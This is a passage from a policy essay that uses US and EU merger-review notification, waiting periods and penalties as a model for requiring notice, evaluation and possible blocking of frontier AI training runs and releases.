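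For now, companies use the old form, though they may choose the longer one. The FTC appealed, and the appeals court refused to restore the longer form during the appeal. It then paused the case until 31 December 2026 so that the agencies could write a new rule, according to Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) quotes the FTC as aiming to publish any proposal by the end of the year. As of early December, it does not appear to have published one.

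A legislature that lets an AI regulator require whatever is "necessary and appropriate" could expect a similar lawsuit. A safer law would list the main fields itself and let the regulator add others when it can point to a case where they would have helped.

### Six possible moments for an AI notice

There are at least six moments at which a developer could report a training run.

| Moment | What the developer knows | What an authority with the power to act could still change |
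|---|---|---|
| Commitment of chips | Planned size, length and design of the run | Whether and how the run starts, and how the developer will protect the parameters |
| Start of training | Final settings and the first measurements of chip performance | The rest of the run, though the developer has committed the money |
| Crossing the threshold | Compute used so far and test results for the unfinished model | The rest of the run, but the parameters already exist and a thief could copy them |
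| End of training | Total compute and the first full test results | Safeguards, internal use and release |
| Internal use | How the model behaves in real work | Who uses the model, what it may do without approval, and release |
| Release | Nearly everything except what outsiders will do with it | Access to a model on the developer's own computers, but very little once the parameters are public |

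If notice is due when a run crosses the threshold, the amount of warning before the run ends will vary widely. The 90-day run in the earlier example uses 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP. At a steady pace, it would pass the EU's threshold on the sixth day and the American one on the fifty-eighth. A 90-day run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP would pass the American threshold only about four days before it ended.

Waiting for release is worse, because a developer may already have used the model in its own research for months.

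Developers know a good deal about a training run in advance. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer has an approximate parameter count three to twelve months before training begins and a preliminary training plan one to three months before. Two to six weeks before, it runs scaling experiments, which are small trial runs that help predict how the large one will go. It then fixes the settings and assigns the chips. These are outsiders' estimates, since most companies keep the process secret, and the stages will vary by developer.

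### When a developer knows it will cross the threshold

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after a model meets the condition for systemic risk or "it becomes known" that it will. The Act's explanatory text adds that providers can know this before training ends, because they have to allocate computing resources in advance, but it does not give a date on which the two weeks start.

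Erben and colleagues think a developer usually knows before training starts that a run will cross the threshold, but their study for the Joint Research Centre gives more than one figure for how long before. In the summary, they say developers are sufficiently certain one to three weeks before the final pre-training run, and they recommend that developers give notice when they settle the allocation of compute, typically three to four weeks before the run. Their table of stages puts the commitment of resources only "days to 2 weeks" before.

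The difference could decide whether the Commission hears about a run before it begins. Suppose a developer becomes certain on 1 June and starts the 90-day run on 8 June. It has until 15 June to notify, and by then the model will have passed 10^25 FLOP. If it had become certain on 11 May, four weeks before the start, the notice would have been due two weeks before training began.

The closest equivalent to a signed merger agreement is the internal decision that assigns chips to a particular run. The developer has to make this decision anyway, and it usually leaves a dated record. Buying the chips is too early to trigger notice, since a company may use them for many models or to serve customers. A clear rule would require notice within three working days of the decision to assign them, and always before training starts. That is little time, but enough to fill in a short form with figures the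 developer already has.

The rule also needs to cover uncertain plans. A developer might budget for a run of 60 to 100 days that would cross the threshold on day 80. It should have to report if the longest run it has budgeted for would cross the threshold, because filing an unnecessary notice is a minor burden compared with having no warning of a run that does cross.

Some developers may stop training in separate runs and instead update one model indefinitely. For these cases, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notice when the developer commits to a training programme that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period. Twelve months would be reasonable, since developers make firm budgets for about that long. If a company adds training to another developer's model, Erben and colleagues would require notice once it is reasonably certain that the combined total will exceed the threshold.

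### A short first notice and a fuller second one

Because test results come only after training, Erben and colleagues recommend a notice in stages: an initial one when the developer allocates compute, a more detailed one after training, and another when the model is final. The second and third could share a form, with the developer filling in only what has changed. The fields might be:

| Field | First notice, before training | Second notice, after training |
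|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Developer, companies under the same control, contractors, and a contact person | Changes only |
| Model | Working name and any earlier model it builds on | Versions that the developer plans to use or release |
| Compute | Number and type of chips, expected utilisation, shortest and longest planned duration, and the resulting estimate | Final total by both estimation methods, with parameters and training tokens |
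| Location | Country and data centre operator | Where the developer stores the parameters |
| Dates | Start, main milestones and expected end | Internal use and release |
| Data | Broad types, including any biological sequences | Main sources, including synthetic data |
| Abilities | Predicted scores on a few agreed tests | Actual scores, including tests of dangerous abilities with generous time and repeated attempts |
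| Security | Security standard and number of people with access to the parameters | Any thefts or breaches, and what the model may do internally without approval |
| Publication | Whether the developer plans to publish the parameters | Final decision and safeguards |
| Internal documents | Passages on abilities and risks from the paper executives used to approve the run | The same for internal use and release |

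The first notice contains less than Erben and colleagues would collect at that stage. They would include the model's architecture and training recipe if officials need them to check the compute estimate. The first notice omits these details because rivals would value them most and officials can prepare for a new model without them. The chip figures already give one compute estimate, and after training the authority can compare it with an estimate based on the architecture and training recipe.

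Comparing predicted test scores with actual ones would show whether a developer understands what it is building. If a company predicts that a model will correctly answer 40 percent of a set of difficult virology questions and the model gets 75 percent right, officials have good reason to look closely, even if the developer thinks its safeguards are adequate. Erben and colleagues mention a similar proposal, under which a regulator could impose further requirements on a developer that predicts badly. Penalties for poor predictions would encourage developers to predict high scores for everything, so it would be better if officials treated a surprise only as a reason to ask questions.

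The field for internal documents applies the main lesson of the HSR form. Executives about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a run will want to know what the model should be able to do, so the papers written for them will probably cover it. Attaching those passages takes little time, and officials can compare them with what the developer tells the public. Some companies would start writing blander papers, as they have for mergers. If a developer had no such passages to attach, the authority would still learn something useful about how the developer makes decisions.

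The developer should file the second notice within two weeks of the end of training, and always before it releases the model or its staff begin using the model for ordinary work. For this deadline, training ends when the developer has a version ready for either purpose, even if it plans to improve the model later. Under the updating rule proposed earlier, the developer would then file again only when total compute had grown by a third.

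Plans also fall through. Under the HSR rules, companies must file again if they don't close the deal within a year after the waiting period ends. Training plans change faster, so a first notice could lapse if the run doesn't start within six months.

Filing the notices would cost little compared with training. If both notices together took 105 hours, as long as the disputed HSR form, and staff and lawyers' time cost $600 an hour, the total would be $63,000. That is less than a tenth of a percent of Heim and Koessler's $70 million estimate for a 10^26 FLOP run. Notices for thirty such models a year would cost developers less than $2 million altogether. The tests could cost far more, but large developers already run many of them.

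### Who may see the notices

American agencies generally can't disclose HSR filings to the public, as the Congressional Research Service notes, although they may use them in proceedings against a merger. In 1985 two federal appeals courts held that the FTC could not share the filings even with state attorneys general, so state officials need the companies' consent to see them. In its request for comments, the FTC asks about seeking similar consent before the agencies share deal information with the defence department. An AI law should specify from the start who may read the reports, because the regulator may need help from other agencies quickly.

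The evaluation staff need the whole notice. A government laboratory that will test the model needs the fields on abilities, dates and safeguards, while a security agency needs those on location and protection against theft. Other departments, including those that buy AI or promote the domestic industry, need neither notice. The law should exempt the notices from public records requests, require a log of everyone who opens them, and bar officials who have read them from working for a rival developer for about a year.

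The European Commission's public list of models with systemic risk could reveal a secret training run if the Commission added a model as soon as it received the first notice. The exception for trade secrets should allow the Commission to wait until the developer announces the model.

Merger authorities have long experience with secrets of this kind. American companies reported 2,555 deals in fiscal year 2026, according to the preliminary count in Robinson (2026), *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*, and advance knowledge of a takeover can be worth millions to a stock trader. But a training run may stay secret for months, whereas companies often announce a large deal when they sign it, which ends much of the secrecy before officials have read the filing.

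A rival who saw a leaked first notice would learn roughly how large a model will be and when to expect it. Rivals can already guess some of this from data centre construction and chip orders. The second notice is more sensitive, because a thief could learn from its test results which model is worth stealing and which safeguards are weak. The developer should therefore file only a summary of the dangerous results and let officials read the details at its offices.

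Nobody has measured how much harm early notice of a training run would prevent. Erben and colleagues give the example of a regulator that needs four weeks to prepare an evaluation. Training usually takes two to six months, so notice on the first day would give that regulator enough time. Notice before training is mainly useful for security, because officials can ask about weak protection before there are any parameters to steal. An authority without the staff to ask those questions would gain little from earlier notice and could accept the first notice on the day training starts.

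## What review follows a notice and who can stop a project

Under the HSR Act, a merger notice starts a waiting period, during which officials decide whether to investigate. Most AI laws don't connect a notice to a review this way. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs but gave officials no power to stop one. The FRONTIER Act would let officials halt a training run, but developers would not have to tell them that it had begun.

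### From filing to decision

The waiting period is normally thirty days, but it is fifteen for a purchase out of bankruptcy or a cash tender offer, in which the buyer offers to buy shares directly from shareholders. Companies can ask for the wait to end early if the agencies see no problem. The agencies granted 1,102 of 1,374 such requests in fiscal year 2016, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. They suspended the practice in February 2021 and granted only eight requests in fiscal years 2022 to 2024 combined. In fiscal year 2025 they granted 265 of 911.

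If officials still have questions as the thirty days run out, the buyer can withdraw its filing and resubmit it within two business days without paying a second fee, which gives officials about another month. A buyer may do this only once per deal, and many do so hoping to avoid a second request.

Companies often need months to answer a second request. The agency then has thirty days once both companies have substantially complied, so a company that answers slowly prolongs its own wait. Officials often negotiate extra time by getting the companies to promise not to close the deal before a certain date.

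In fiscal year 2025 the agencies opened an initial investigation into 189 deals and issued 41 second requests. They issued none for the 61 deals worth less than $150 million, but four for the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion.

The agencies took action against eighteen deals that year. They sued over five and settled five others as they announced their objections. The companies abandoned four and restructured the remaining four. In a settlement, the companies usually sell the part of the business in which they compete. For example, the convenience store company Couche-Tard had to sell 35 gas stations when it bought a rival chain's stations for $1.57 billion. Lawsuits can end the same way. After the Justice Department sued UnitedHealth over its purchase of Amedisys, the companies agreed to sell at least 164 home health and hospice locations.

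The agencies explain few of the investigations that end without a case. Akin Gump's *Agency Time Report* (2026) counts 16 announced enforcement actions in calendar year 2025, although the agencies issued an average of 52 second requests a year between fiscal years 2021 and 2024. Outsiders usually can't tell whether officials found nothing wrong or the companies quietly dropped the deal.

### What the government has to prove

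Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that "may" substantially lessen competition, so the government has to show that harm is reasonably probable, not certain.

The government has the burden of proof, and courts usually take its case in three steps. The agency first defines a market and shows that the merger would leave one company with too much of it. In a 1963 bank case, the Supreme Court held that a 30 percent share was enough to presume harm. The companies can then respond with other evidence, for instance that new competitors could easily enter the market. If that evidence is convincing, the agency must offer more, and it loses if the judge remains undecided.

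The first step was easy in the JenaValve case, because Edwards would have owned both of the heart valves in American trials. But the FTC lost in 2025 when it sued to stop the investment firm GTCR, which owned Biocoat, from buying Surmodics. Biocoat and Surmodics were the two largest makers of certain coatings for medical devices. By the time the court ruled, the lawsuit had led the companies to sell part of Biocoat's coatings business.

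Merger challenges rarely reach a full trial. The agency asks for a preliminary injunction, and if the judge grants it, most companies abandon the deal because they can't keep their financing in place and retain their staff for another year.

### Deadlines in the European Union

The European Commission must decide on every merger that companies notify to it. It has 25 working days for a first review and 90 more for an in-depth one, which can be extended to 35 and 125 if the companies offer remedies or agree to an extension. The Commission must prohibit a merger that would significantly impede effective competition. Since a 2023 judgment of the EU Court of Justice, it has had to show that this harm is more likely than not.

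Companies in the EU therefore need a decision before they can complete a merger, while companies in the United States can do so unless a court orders them not to. The EU Merger Regulation narrows this difference by treating a merger as approved if the Commission misses its deadline, but officials rarely miss it. They can suspend the deadline when companies withhold information, and they expect companies to discuss a draft filing with them beforehand, sometimes for months.

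### Mergers that companies never propose

Enforcement figures don't count the deals that companies drop before filing. Wollmann's study of the 2001 exemption suggested that the prospect of review deters far more mergers than the agencies block.

Barrios and Wollmann (2022), in *A New Era of Midnight Mergers*, tested this idea with a different rule. American securities law requires a listed company to promptly announce a completed purchase worth at least 10 percent of the buyer's assets. They compared mergers just above and just below that line from 2002 to 2016, using only mergers too small for an HSR filing. The share of mergers with a public report was 34 percent higher above the line, and the share between companies in the same industry was 11 percent lower. The share of same-industry mergers showed no such drop among larger deals, which the agencies already knew about from HSR filings.

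Investors would have read the announcements in both groups. The difference most likely arose because buyers avoided acquiring a competitor when the announcement would have alerted the antitrust agencies.

An AI developer might respond to review in a similar way. If it knows that officials will ask who can copy the model's parameters, it may restrict access before it files, and officials will not record that improvement as a result of their review. But a company drops a merger because it expects officials to see the deal and to have legal grounds for stopping it. If officials have no legal grounds for stopping a model, a developer has less reason to change its plans.

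### What can follow notice of an AI model

The table arranges the main AI rules and proposals roughly by how much power officials have.

| Rule | What officials may do | Must a release wait? | Can officials stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Read reports and test results | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Demand documents, evaluate the model, require changes or withdrawal | No | No express power |
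| White House framework of 2026 | Review a model and ask the developer to limit its release | Up to 30 days, by agreement | No known power |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Suspend or restrict a model in an emergency | Only if officials issue an order | Yes, in an emergency |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Set safety requirements, test models, stop dangerous ones | Yes, for testing | Not yet clear |
| MONITOR Act | Approve or refuse a release | Yes | Not yet clear |

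Under Executive Order 14110, developers reported their training plans, their measures to protect the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. President Biden based this requirement on an old law that lets the government collect information from industry. The law did not let him forbid a release, so officials who read an alarming report could only contact the company.

The European Commission can do much more. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, carry out evaluations, request access to models and fine companies up to 3 percent of their global turnover, as Stan reported. Under Article 93 of the AI Act it can also ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it, and a provider that refuses may be fined. But the Act has no waiting period, so a provider can notify the Commission and publish the model's parameters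 on the same day. An order to withdraw the model would then do little.

The FRONTIER Act would allow orders against the development, internal use or deployment of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem if there was time. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

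These limits would stop a temporary ban from becoming permanent through neglect. However, the two orders together last 135 days, and a model that can help someone make a virus will be just as dangerous after they expire. Officials would have to make their case again every three months for as long as the danger lasted.

The Secretary would also need to know about the danger. Under the bill, large developers must report catastrophic risks from their models, and the verification organisations that the very largest developers hire must refer an imminent risk within 72 hours. Neither duty covers a smaller or newer developer that is training a frontier model and hasn't noticed a problem. A notice before training would give the Secretary a reason to ask that developer about the risks.

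The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have released only an outline. The announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office promises federal safety requirements and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring developers to get approval before every covered release. Under this licensing system, a model would stay off the market if officials did nothing, which is the reverse of the usual position in merger law.

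Senators also discussed letting the federal government block the release of AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September plan that would have let a company challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of that month.

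### What the White House now asks for

No American statute requires developers to get federal permission before releasing a model. In early June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for reviewing "covered frontier models". HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the order provides for a review of up to thirty days, aimed mainly at hacking abilities and other threats to national security, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute authorizing it.

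Within about two weeks, the government went beyond voluntary review and barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export law is a poor fit for a model that people use over the internet.

Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), it was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

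In August the leading developers met at the White House and agreed to a more detailed framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish it, so the public does not know which models it covers, what thresholds it uses or which "trusted partners" get early access. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still could not establish which models were covered. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that, around the end of October, the White House declined to release key documents that a nonprofit had requested under freedom of information law.

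In practice, the developer of a leading American model offers it for review before release, may wait up to thirty days, and may have to accept a narrower launch. It could legally refuse, but it would have to consider what happened to Fable 5. The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had already reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

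Secrecy is a serious weakness in such a system. Some of the tests may need to stay classified, because a published list of dangerous questions would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But a company can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat rivals alike. If merger officials used secret standards, companies could not predict which deals to avoid, and review would deter good mergers about as often as bad ones.

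The FRONTIER Act would replace part of this system. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes that the act's emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

### Whether training should wait

No AI law in force makes a developer wait before training a model. The White House requests that have become public concern who may use a finished model. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could interrupt a training run, but a developer could start one without asking for permission.

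A waiting period before training would be expensive. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the 90-day run on 50,000 chips in the earlier example would cost about $109 million. If the chips sat idle for 30 days, the developer would lose about $36 million. It could reduce the loss by filing early or using the chips for something else, but a small developer that had rented them for a single run might have no other use for them.

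Officials would also have little to examine during those thirty days. Merging companies already have customers, prices and competitors, so an agency can study the effects of a deal before it closes. Before a training run, there is no model to test. Officials can ask how the developer will protect the parameters, but they can do that without delaying the run. An emergency power could be used against a developer with no real protection.

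A wait makes more sense after training, when there is a model to test and the developer has not yet released it or used it for ordinary work inside the company. The wait could begin with the second notice, which contains the test results. Thirty days would match both the HSR Act and the June order. Officials could end the wait early for a model that resembled one they had already tested, as merger officials do for harmless deals. If the results worried them, they could ask for more tests, and the wait would restart once the developer had supplied the new results.

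The delay would still have drawbacks. Customers would get a useful model a month later, including some who might have used it sooner to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers did. Developers in countries without a waiting period could release first. These are good reasons to end most reviews early, but they are weaker for the few models whose tests show a dangerous ability.

### When the reviewer runs out of time

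If an American agency misses its deadline, the companies may close their deal. OpenAI proposed a similar default for AI in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, would evaluate every frontier model before release. It could not block a model, and developers could go ahead if it had not finished in time. Khan (2026) examines the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and concludes that the requirement would have real force only if the Center had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

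The default works tolerably in merger control because the agencies can concentrate on the roughly one deal in fifty that they examine closely. They can also sue after the waiting period ends, although undoing the deal is then much harder. An AI regulator could not skip close review of 98 percent of its cases as safely, because a frontier model is much more likely than an average merger to need it.

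Under licensing, a developer must wait for approval, so an understaffed office would delay harmless models. Officials would face pressure to approve them quickly, and applicants with good political connections might get to the front of the queue. Officials are also blamed more for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a useful one, so delays would probably grow even with enough staff.

The better default depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. If the model will run only on the developer's computers, the developer should be free to release it when the thirty days end, because officials can still order it switched off. If the developer plans to publish the parameters of a model that has shown a dangerous ability, it should have to wait for a decision. To limit delay, the law could give officials ninety days to decide, after which they would have to ask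 a judge for more time. This rule would be stricter for developers of open models than for their closed rivals, and they would object to that, but nobody can reverse the publication of a model's parameters.

Any of these defaults requires people who can test models. Suppose a careful evaluation takes six people four weeks. The EU's 36-person evaluation unit could then run six evaluations at once if its staff did nothing else. If ten developers finished training in the same month, four models would not be evaluated before a thirty-day deadline. Competing developers often release models within weeks of one another, so the unit should plan for the busiest month rather than the average one.

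The American government has had a similar problem. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, criticised the interventions of June 2026. He said officials had done no preparatory work and hired no experts, and he called the result an "almost vibes-based system".

The two merger agencies get much of their money from filing fees. In 2025 the fee ranged from $30,000 for the smallest reportable deals to $2.39 million for deals worth about $5.6 billion or more. The 19 deals above $10 billion in fiscal year 2025 would have brought in around $45 million. Congress counts the fees toward the agencies' budgets, so the companies that need review pay for a large part of it. But the income falls when fewer companies merge, and an agency can't easily lay off investigators and rehire them two years later.

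An AI law could set a fee of $500,000 for each training run above 10^26 FLOP, which is less than 1 percent of what Heim and Koessler estimate such a run costs. Thirty runs a year would bring in $15 million, enough to employ about fifty specialists at a full cost of $300,000 each. Experienced AI researchers can earn far more at the companies they would be reviewing, so the regulator would also need exemptions from ordinary government pay scales.

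Private evaluators could do some of the work, as the FRONTIER Act proposes for the largest developers. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out that no independent market for such services exists yet, and argues that the government has to supply them first. Khan's practical argument for the same order is that, with roughly five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry that depends on five customers.

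### A legal test for dangerous models

Merger officials read a filing to decide whether the deal may substantially lessen competition. A law on AI models needs an equivalent test.

The FRONTIER Act allows emergency orders only when a catastrophic risk is imminent, meaning present or impending. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model escaping its developer's control or giving help with a biological or cyber weapon that is not otherwise publicly available. A model that might help a terrorist next year could fail to qualify as an imminent risk today, although its parameters might be widely distributed by next year.

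The Clayton Act lets the government act against a merger that has a reasonable probability of harming competition. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that safety advocates thought this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that stopping one might be harder than under existing law. Merger officials also have to go to court, but they have a waiting period in which to prepare their case and don't have to show that the harm is imminent. Anthropic had published a framework in June under which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed safety tests.

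The bill's other standard requires verification organisations to assess whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would be very hard to apply. A popular model might save millions of people an hour a week, and an evaluator would have to weigh those hours against a small chance of an epidemic. A sufficiently useful model could justify almost any risk. The Supreme Court rejected this kind of calculation for mergers in the 1963 bank case, holding that wider social or economic benefits could not justify a merger that harmed competition.

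A test closer to the Clayton Act would forbid a developer to release a model, or use it for ordinary work, if doing so may substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Courts could follow the same three steps as in merger cases:

1. The regulator shows that the model gives substantial help with a catastrophic act. For example, suppose people without training complete 20 percent of the steps in a harmless imitation of a weapons task when they use ordinary sources, and 60 percent when they use the model. The law could presume a substantial increase in risk whenever the success rate at least doubled.
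2. The developer can answer that its safeguards prevent this help from reaching users, for instance by showing that outside testers failed to get around them in several weeks of trying.
3. If the answer is convincing, the regulator has to produce more evidence, such as a weakness in the safeguards or a plan to publish the parameters, which would let anyone remove them.

Comparing a model with ordinary sources lets a second company claim that its model adds nothing new once another company has published one that can help with the task. Each later release would then be lawful because of the first. Regulators could avoid this by comparing a model with what people can do without any advanced AI. But a developer might then have to keep safeguards on an ability that anyone can already download elsewhere, which would annoy its customers and protect few people. It would be sensible to use the stricter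 comparison only while the earlier model is hard to obtain or run.

Another objection is that suitable tests don't exist. Khan notes that the field has no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development, and that even tests for weapons and hacking abilities lack agreed methods. A regulator could begin with weapons and hacking, where some tests exist, and rely on emergency powers for the rest. Merger law also began with a vague phrase, and the Supreme Court did not announce its 30 percent presumption until 49 years after Congress passed the Clayton Act. AI regulators will not have that long, but they can start examining models before they have a complete set of tests.

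Supporters of regulation disagree about who should set the tests. In a September 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping today's technical standards out of the statute, because they would soon be out of date. A law can satisfy both if Congress writes the general test, as it did in the Clayton Act, and a regulator publishes the current evaluations and revises them as models change.

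A notice would be of some use even without a legal test. Officials could warn a developer that foreign spies were interested in its model, prepare for new hacking abilities, or quickly find the right person when something went wrong. Legislators would also have real figures to help them write a better law. These benefits probably justify the estimated cost of $63,000 per run, so a legislature need not wait until it agrees on a test to require notice.

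But officials who learn of a danger and have no proper legal power to address it will look for an improper one, as the use of export controls against Fable 5 suggests. With a published test, officials would know when they may act, and the developer could argue in court that the test had not been met.

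## Finding unreported runs and penalising those who do not file

Most developers will probably report their training runs, because a short notice takes little work and they will have to deal with the same regulator for years. For the others, a reporting law needs a way to find unreported runs and a penalty large enough to deter them. Merger agencies have had fifty years of practice at both, though a large purchase is much harder to hide than a training run.

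### How merger officials learn of missed filings

American officials read newspapers and trade publications, looking for deals that companies should have reported. Competitors, customers and suppliers also tell them about mergers.

A later filing can expose an earlier omission. In the FTC's case over Edwards's purchase of JC Medical, the alleged violation came to light while the agency was investigating a separate deal, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. If Edwards hadn't tried to buy JenaValve a day later, officials might never have looked at the smaller purchase.

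Many companies report their own missed filings. The FTC tells a company that discovers one to contact the agency immediately and submit the filing late. The company must attach a signed letter explaining why the violation occurred, how it found the mistake and whether it gained any advantage. A&O Shearman's *HSR in transition* reports that the agencies received 32 of these corrective filings in fiscal year 2024 and brought two penalty actions, but nobody knows how many missed filings go undetected.

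When deciding whether to seek a penalty, the FTC considers whether the company was merely negligent, corrected the mistake promptly, benefited from it and took steps to prevent another. A first honest mistake therefore often goes unpunished, but a second is more likely to lead to a penalty. LexBlog reports that Okumus, an investor who called a missed filing inadvertent but had already failed to report a purchase of Web.com shares in 2014, paid $180,000.

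### What violations have cost

The maximum HSR penalty is $53,088 a day for each violation. Lindsay and colleagues expected it to rise to about $54,540 in 2026, but a memo from the White House budget office, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, cancelled that year's increases because a lapse in government funding had left a gap in the price data.

A company that violated the Act for a year could owe 365 × $53,088, or about $19.4 million. That is 14 percent of the price of a deal just above the lower threshold, but only 0.2 percent of a $10 billion deal. The buyer and seller can each owe this penalty, which would double both percentages.

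Companies can also break the Act after filing. In July 2021 the oil producer Verdun agreed to buy EP Energy for $1.4 billion. The FTC alleged that Verdun and XCL, a producer under the same management, began running parts of EP's business as soon as they signed the agreement. They stopped its planned drilling and coordinated with it on customer contracts and prices. Lawyers call this "gun jumping". It lasted 94 days and left EP short of oil when prices were at their highest in years. In January 2025 the three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, an American record for gun jumping but only 0.4 percent of the deal's value.

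Edwards's settlement was a larger share of the deal price. Edwards had agreed to pay $115 million upfront for JC Medical and to invest $25 million in the seller, Genesis MedTech. The FTC argued that the two payments should be counted together, which would put the deal above the $119.5 million threshold. In July 2026 Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million, although both deny wrongdoing. The total is about a tenth of JC Medical's upfront price and slightly exceeds the previous record for failing to file, $11 million in 2016, according to Weil's *Mind the Threshold*.

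In the largest case, the Justice Department sued the private equity firm KKR in January 2025 over at least 16 deals from 2021 and 2022. It alleged that KKR altered documents in its filings for eight deals, omitted required documents for ten and didn't file at all for two, with some deals involving more than one violation. The department put the maximum penalty at more than $650 million. In August 2026 KKR agreed to pay $250 million, more than 20 times the previous HSR record, while maintaining that it had acted in good faith. Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026) adds that, according to KKR, outside law firms would reimburse it in full.

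Together, the deals were worth more than $24.7 billion, according to Outlook Business' *KKR will pay $250 million to settle a US DOJ case*, so even this penalty was only about 1 percent of their value. The settlement also covers more than those deals, because the Justice Department's *Stipulation and Order* (2026) releases KKR and the companies it owns from all claims over HSR filings due before the lawsuit.

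Medina, Whittaker and Lang (2026) report in *Private equity firm KKR to pay $250M for alleged HSR Act violations* that the court approved the stipulation on 28 August. The court can enter the final judgment only after a 60-day public comment period, and does not appear to have done so as of early December. Law360's *EU Says PE Firm KKR May Have Misled Merger Review* reports that the European Commission has alleged that KKR may have given misleading information during the review of a different deal, its $23.7 billion purchase of NetCo.

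An AI law should cover all three kinds of violation by developers: not filing, filing a notice that leaves out the worrying test results, and starting to use a model for ordinary work before a waiting period ends.

### Checking the figures that developers report

In a merger, the buyer and seller both file, so officials can compare their filings, but an AI developer files alone. Erben and colleagues divide the task of checking on developers into verifying the compute figures they report and finding the runs they don't.

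The easiest check is to compare the hardware estimate with the parameter estimate. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. That is very lenient, since they write that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. A threefold difference would be a good reason to ask for the underlying records.

Electricity use provides a third estimate. An H100 chip needs roughly one kilowatt, including cooling, so the 90-day run on 50,000 chips in the earlier example would use about 108 gigawatt-hours. If the data centre used twice as much during those months, officials could ask what the rest was for. But the developer supplies most of the inputs for these checks, so officials are more likely to catch careless mistakes than carefully falsified records.

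Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already record the type of chip, the hours each customer uses and the network connections, mainly for billing and operations. Ansari rates the use of these records as "currently deployable". Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours gives an upper limit on the training compute, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work. Software that examines power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who try to mislead it.

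A regulator could get much of the benefit by asking the cloud company to confirm how many chips the developer reserved and for which dates. The cloud company would be a second filer, like the seller in a merger. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version for the EU, in which developers request the cloud company's reservation records to show that they have complied. About 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would struggle to compel the companies that run them to hand over records.

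This confirmation is much weaker evidence when the developer owns the data centre or belongs to the same group as the cloud company. Officials would then have to inspect the developer's own logs. Chips that counted their own operations and protected the count from tampering would solve the problem, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take up to four years to develop and another four to come into wide use.

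### Looking for runs that nobody reported

Banks have to identify their customers to help prevent money laundering, and cloud companies could do the same for customers who rent a lot of computing power. Executive Order 14110 directed American cloud companies to identify foreigners who used their computers to train highly capable models. A cloud company can monitor how many chip-hours a customer uses without looking at its data or code. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips like the H100. A law could require the cloud company to alert the regulator when a customer reached a quarter of that, or about 17 million chip-hours. The regulator would then check whether the customer had filed a notice.

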